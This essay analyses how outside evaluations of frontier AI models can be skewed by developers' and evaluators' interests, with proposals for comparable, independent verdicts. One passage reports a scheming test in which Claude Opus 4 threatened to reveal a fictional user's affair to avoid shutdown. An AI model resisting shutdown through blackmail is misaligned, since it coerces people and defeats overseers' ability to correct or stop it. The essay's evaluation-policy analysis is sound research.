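Adjustable thresholds let developers use what they learn. In late 2026, OpenAI proposed industry limits on how far AI may surpass people. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* quotes a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that these limits "can increase over time" as human capabilities and confidence in safety measures grow. The post gives no condition for lowering them. A rule that worked in both directions would tighten the limit if a serious incident reduced confidence.

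Confidence is also a poor trigger for revising a threshold if the developer measures its own confidence. Staff who want to release a model will look harder for evidence that a threshold is too strict than for evidence that it is too lenient. Years without a disaster may make a threshold seem too cautious even if the safeguards it triggered prevented one. After several revisions that each looked reasonable, a developer could be accepting a risk that it would have rejected if proposed all at once. Comparing each new version with the original, as well as with the previous one, would make this visible.

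Developers can combine the two approaches by allowing thresholds to change but fixing the rules for changing them. They could tighten a threshold immediately, but loosen it only if an outside body agrees and only for models they haven't yet tested. Model Q, which scored 52%, would then keep its safeguards after the cut score rose from 50% to 55%, and the higher score would apply from the next model onwards. If 55% was right all along, Q's users would face unnecessary restrictions for one model generation. That usually does less harm than letting a developer choose the passing score after seeing the result.

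## What developers, evaluators and governments stand to gain from a result

Changing a passing score after the test is the most visible way to get a convenient verdict. Developers and evaluators make dozens of smaller choices earlier, such as the token budget or the number of days allowed for testing, and they can usually defend each one on technical grounds. These choices can favour one side without anyone cheating, because an engineer who is happy with a result has little reason to try another prompt.

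### Where interests can affect a score

A developer wants high scores on public capability rankings because they help it win customers and investors. Chowdhury and Kumar, in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, criticize leaderboards for encouraging cherry-picking and training for the test. On tests for dangerous abilities, a developer usually wants a low score, because a high one brings safeguards or a delay. It therefore has a reason to give its model a large budget on capability tests and a small one on tests for dangerous abilities.

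Outsiders can look for signs that a developer tested a model's dangerous capabilities less thoroughly than its advertised ones by comparing the two test setups. For example, a developer might announce a coding score from runs of 100 million tokens with four attempts per task, but base its verdict on the model's hacking ability on runs of 10 million tokens with one attempt. There may be a good reason for the difference, but the developer should have to give it.

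A high danger score may benefit a developer, because a reputation for exceptional hacking skill could help sell the model to security teams. OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the company's Critical level even though this brought restrictions on its own product. Having an interest in a result is a reason for others to check it, but doesn't prove it wrong.

| Party | What it wants | Choices it can influence | What would reveal the influence |
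|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, on a ranking | High score | Harness, budget, which results to announce | A list of every test run; a score from a shared setup |
| Developer, near a danger threshold | Usually a low score | Harness, budget, late access, excluded tasks | The setup behind its advertised scores; results with the excluded tasks put back |
| Private evaluator | Access, income, reputation | Scope, effort, wording, which findings to publish | Contract terms; its results on models it can test without permission |
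| Government institute | Cooperation, fit with national policy | Which models and dangers to test, when to publish | A testing plan fixed in advance; the same setup for foreign and domestic models |

Private evaluators need access to unreleased models, which only developers can give. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that working with such models and using companies' products without paying for all the computing "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR says it takes no other payment from AI companies or their employees. It also disclosed that some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with company staff. An evaluator that had the same ties but didn't disclose them would appear more independent, so the number of ties disclosed is a poor basis for ranking evaluators.

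Some evaluators accept money from the developers they assess. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in credits for using its models, and that payment never depends on the result. But OpenAI still chooses whom to invite next time, so an evaluator could lose its next contract by reporting an unwelcome finding. The nonprofit AVERI avoids this problem by refusing cash from frontier AI companies, and it took no compensation for its audit of Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). However, AVERI still needed Google DeepMind to give it access for the audit.

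Evaluators who want attention can also skew results toward alarming behaviour. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a scenario in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose a fictional user's affair if he shut it down. The study's lead author told Transformer that he wanted a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible". The researchers had kept closing off the model's other options until it resorted to blackmail, which most news coverage left out. An evaluator reporting such a result should say how many scenarios it tried first.

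Evaluators can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, so scores on those models provide a baseline for detecting the effect of access. Suppose an evaluator usually scores open models one point lower than other evaluators do, but scores one company's closed models six points lower. The extra five points might come from a technical problem with the company's servers or from reluctance to upset the company. The evaluator's logs would help to determine which explanation is right.

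Time limits are easier to see. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology skills, agreed to evaluate Astra in five business days but got four. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations, notes that evaluators often need at least 20 days. Rushed tests tend to produce low scores, which usually suit the developer, even when the tests were rushed only because the launch was.

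A developer can also influence what the public sees. Under the contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025, the evaluator's own work and the terms of the contract are confidential. Evaluators need OpenAI's written approval to publish results from unreleased models. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Such a review can catch mistakes, but it also lets the tested company influence what counts as a mistake.

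Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, warn about exit clauses, which let a developer keep adverse findings private and disclose only that a review took place. Suppose a developer hires four evaluators under such clauses and releases only the most favourable report. With the cut score of 60% and the clearing line of 53% used earlier, each evaluator has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model that is exactly at the threshold. If the evaluators' errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the four does so is about 19%. A public register that listed each evaluation before testing started would show that three reports were missing.

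METR's *Frontier Risk Report* avoided this problem. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information and let it publish without their approval. However, METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers can't tell where context is missing.

Government institutes don't sell evaluations, but the British and American ones rely on developers' agreement to test unreleased models, and they answer to politicians. In a July 2025 report, the UK AI Security Institute criticised the tests evaluators use to detect scheming, where a model secretly works against its users or developers. It said many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, cited the report as evidence that such tests were designed to grab headlines. Even if the criticism is sound, it may be useful to a government that doesn't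 want to regulate.

Governments can also want different things from each other. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the White House settled for voluntary pledges in September 2026, and that California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. A state evaluator and a federal one could therefore face opposite pressures over the same model. National interest is also strong when an institute tests a foreign rival's model, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Fixed scaffolds and token budgets help guard against bias if the institute also applies them to its own country's models.

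### OpenAI's request that evaluators use Codex

In May 2026, OpenAI said it was giving evaluators specific guidance on maximum elicitation. It also asked anyone testing its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its agent software, which it called "a common floor".

OpenAI has a good case for asking evaluators to add a Codex run. A weak harness can lower a score by dozens of points, as it did on ARC-AGI-3, and the developer knows which features its model depends on. If the verdict is based on an evaluator's highest credible score, adding a Codex run can't lower that score, but it could raise it enough to get OpenAI's own models restricted.

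A minimum also needn't limit anyone. The UK AI Security Institute used Codex to build the custom harness with which it attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards.

The less favourable reading is that the company being tested is helping to design the test. An evaluator with four days might spend three of them following OpenAI's guidance, leaving one for its own ideas. OpenAI has presumably tested its models in Codex already, so the outside evaluation would largely repeat what OpenAI knows and miss the same problems.

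With a cut score of 60%, OpenAI's request could either prevent a mistake or contribute to one. Suppose one evaluator gets 51% with its own harness and would have cleared the model, but the Codex run gives 64% and shows that the model is over the threshold. Another evaluator gets 52% with Codex and runs out of time before it can use its own harness, which would have given 63%.

The request seems sensible for danger tests as long as the evaluator still has time to use its own methods. It would be easier to judge if OpenAI published the guidance, leaving out anything that would help an attacker, and if evaluators reported how often their own setups beat Codex.

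Codex is a more doubtful choice for comparing models from different companies. OpenAI suggests using the open-source version of Codex as a fixed harness for coding tests across different systems. Competitors' models may do worse in software built around OpenAI's models, which would help OpenAI in a ranking. An evaluator should therefore repeat such a comparison with at least one harness from another company.

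### Whether anyone acts on the findings

An honest result matters less if nobody responds to it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, examined 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. Stephen Casper and three co-authors identified 1,120 findings in these reports and classified 211 of them as adverse results about a specific model or developer that might indicate a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks.

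Of those, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the study found no specific and proportionate company response on the public record. It found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those involved binding action.

The 86% probably overstates how often companies ignored a finding. The study counted a response only if it was public and explicitly credited the finding, so a company that quietly fixed a flaw would appear to have done nothing. The study is better evidence that outsiders can't see what happens to findings. Casper has also argued elsewhere for stronger outside evaluation, so other researchers should repeat the classification.

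Companies and governments report changes following outside evaluation. OpenAI altered its worst-case testing of its open-weight gpt-oss models after outside assessors reviewed the method. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI says that work by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute led to concrete improvements in its systems. According to *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, CAISI says that its work with Anthropic and OpenAI uncovered vulnerabilities that the companies later patched.

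The companies and the institutes both benefit from telling these stories, though that doesn't make the stories false. A bigger limitation is that they concern test methods and safeguards, which a company can often fix without giving up a launch. A finding that a model is over a capability threshold may prevent the launch. None of these examples shows an outside evaluator reversing a developer's conclusion about whether a model had crossed a threshold.

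### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Researchers have tested what happens when the audited party no longer chooses and pays its auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants.

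About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent staff then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters cut the most.

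The random design makes it hard to explain these results by differences between plants. But the researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve without central payment or repeat checks.

| Change in Gujarat | Counterpart for AI | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A public body assigns evaluators | There are only a few dozen organisations, with different skills |
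| Fixed fee from a central pool | Developers pay into a shared fund | Evaluators still depend on developers for access |
| Repeat measurements | A second evaluator reruns a sample of tasks | It needs the same model and must try at least as hard |
| Extra pay for accuracy | Pay depends on agreement with the rerun | It could penalise an evaluator who elicits more |

The finding about incentives probably carries over best, because AI developers also choose their evaluators and often pay them. The size of the effect may differ, because Gujarat's auditors reported plainly false readings, whereas an AI evaluator can honestly produce a low score by using an ordinary harness and stopping early. A second evaluator who stopped equally early would confirm that score, so the repeat check would catch the problem only if the second evaluator had more time or a stronger setup.

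Gujarat also had a legal limit, an agreed way to measure emissions and a regulator that could punish plants. Central payment and random assignment wouldn't supply any of these for AI. Researchers could still use the test for clustering. It would be suspicious if many models scored just below a fixed cut score and few just above it. But collecting enough results would take years, and developers would have to publish their cut scores.

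### Competition among rating agencies

Companies that issue bonds usually choose and pay the agencies that rate them. An agency with a reputation for accuracy should do better in the long run, but a lenient one may win more business this year. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied what happened as a third large agency, Fitch, took market share from Moody's and Standard & Poor's. The two older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting which companies would default.

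That study was observational, and Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that differed in other ways. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) adjusted for differences between industries and found no link between Fitch's market share and higher ratings. The evidence that competition itself inflates ratings is therefore mixed.

Who pays the competitor may matter more. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, found that Standard & Poor's ratings became more responsive to credit risk after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, started rating the same companies. For AI, a comparable rival might be an evaluator that is funded by insurers or governments and tests the same models as the developers' chosen evaluators.

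Reputation is likely to be a weaker check on AI evaluators than on credit rating agencies. Enough companies default for investors to learn eventually which agency was too generous. If an evaluator wrongly clears a dangerous model, the model may cause no disaster for years, or ever, leaving the mistake undiscovered. Regular tests of evaluators on models with known abilities would have to help show which evaluators are too lenient, as defaults do for rating agencies.

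### Making evaluators more independent, and making verdicts more comparable

Independent evaluators can still get different results. The three government institutes that tested Llama in 2024 had no commercial interest in the result, but their scores on one test differed by 9.4 points because they used different prompts.

In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the Belfer study's Stephen Casper. Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access like that of its employees. The signatories want them to have no other significant business with the company, control their own reports and be protected from retaliation. They also ask companies to limit redactions to matters such as security and privacy, and to give evaluators the same access as senior staff who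 do comparable risk assessments.

These conditions mostly make evaluators more independent. Accenture, which Anthropic chose as its first embedded evaluator that month, seems to fail one of them. NPR reports that the consulting firm also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools.

As one of its conditions, the Forum asks companies to embed several evaluators and let them report how their conclusions differ. This could help with comparability, but the Forum asks for evaluators "across a range of priority risk areas", so a company might appoint one for each area and never have two test the same thing.

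The first phase of OpenAI's embedded assessments is unlikely to produce a second capability score to compare with OpenAI's own, because it focuses on alignment (whether models behave as intended) and safeguards. OpenAI announced Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and each has its own subject. In September, OpenAI had listed capability assessments among its four priorities, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*.

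The programme also gives assessors less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

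Apollo's publication terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), are better than an exit clause. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. To publish something it learned from an employee, Apollo needs formal confirmation from OpenAI or independent evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

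Embedded evaluators can see things that a test of the finished model would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while developers are using a model internally, long before release. An embedded evaluator could also make scores more comparable by checking the budgets, logs and excluded tasks behind a developer's own results. But access alone is not enough, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests, so the evaluator would also have to publish those details in a standard form.

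Legislators can require more of developers than an evaluator can negotiate. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, makes large developers publish how they define and assess their danger thresholds and how they use outside evaluators. It doesn't require them to use outside evaluators, and each developer can choose its own thresholds. Another California bill, AB 1405, proposed a state register of AI auditors through which people could report misconduct. A register would make it easier to identify and remove bad auditors, but two honest auditors could still use different harnesses and reach different verdicts.

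NPR reported in September 2026 that no law yet required outside evaluations. In Illinois, SB 315 addresses independent audits of AI developers. An auditor may only check whether a developer followed its own framework, without testing the model's capabilities, so two developers with very different thresholds could both pass. To make verdicts comparable, a law would also have to specify some shared tasks, or at least a common record of test conditions.

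The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) points out that the code doesn't specify what "appropriate" means. This leaves developers and evaluators to bargain over the details. For example, a developer could argue that four business days is appropriate, while an evaluator could argue for 20.

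The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker because it is voluntary. Executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The steps NPR describes don't include a common test or cut score, so each company could hire a different auditor, keep its own thresholds and still honour the pledge. The accord may have made outside assessment more common, since OpenAI says its embedded programme supports the commitments it made there.

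*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (November 2026) addresses comparability more directly. It proposes that a public body designate private organisations to check AI systems. Each check would end in a public statement with required sections on what the evaluation covered, its result and its limitations. The organisations would also share anonymised, aggregated information about their measurement tools, common failures and trends in evaluators' performance.

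If one evaluator's scores were regularly five points below the others', published trends could reveal the gap to the public body, which could then adjust for it or investigate. But an evaluator that found a better way to elicit a dangerous ability would also look like an outlier, and might drop the method to stay close to the average. The public body should therefore record why each evaluator's scores differ, and give credit when the reason is better elicitation.
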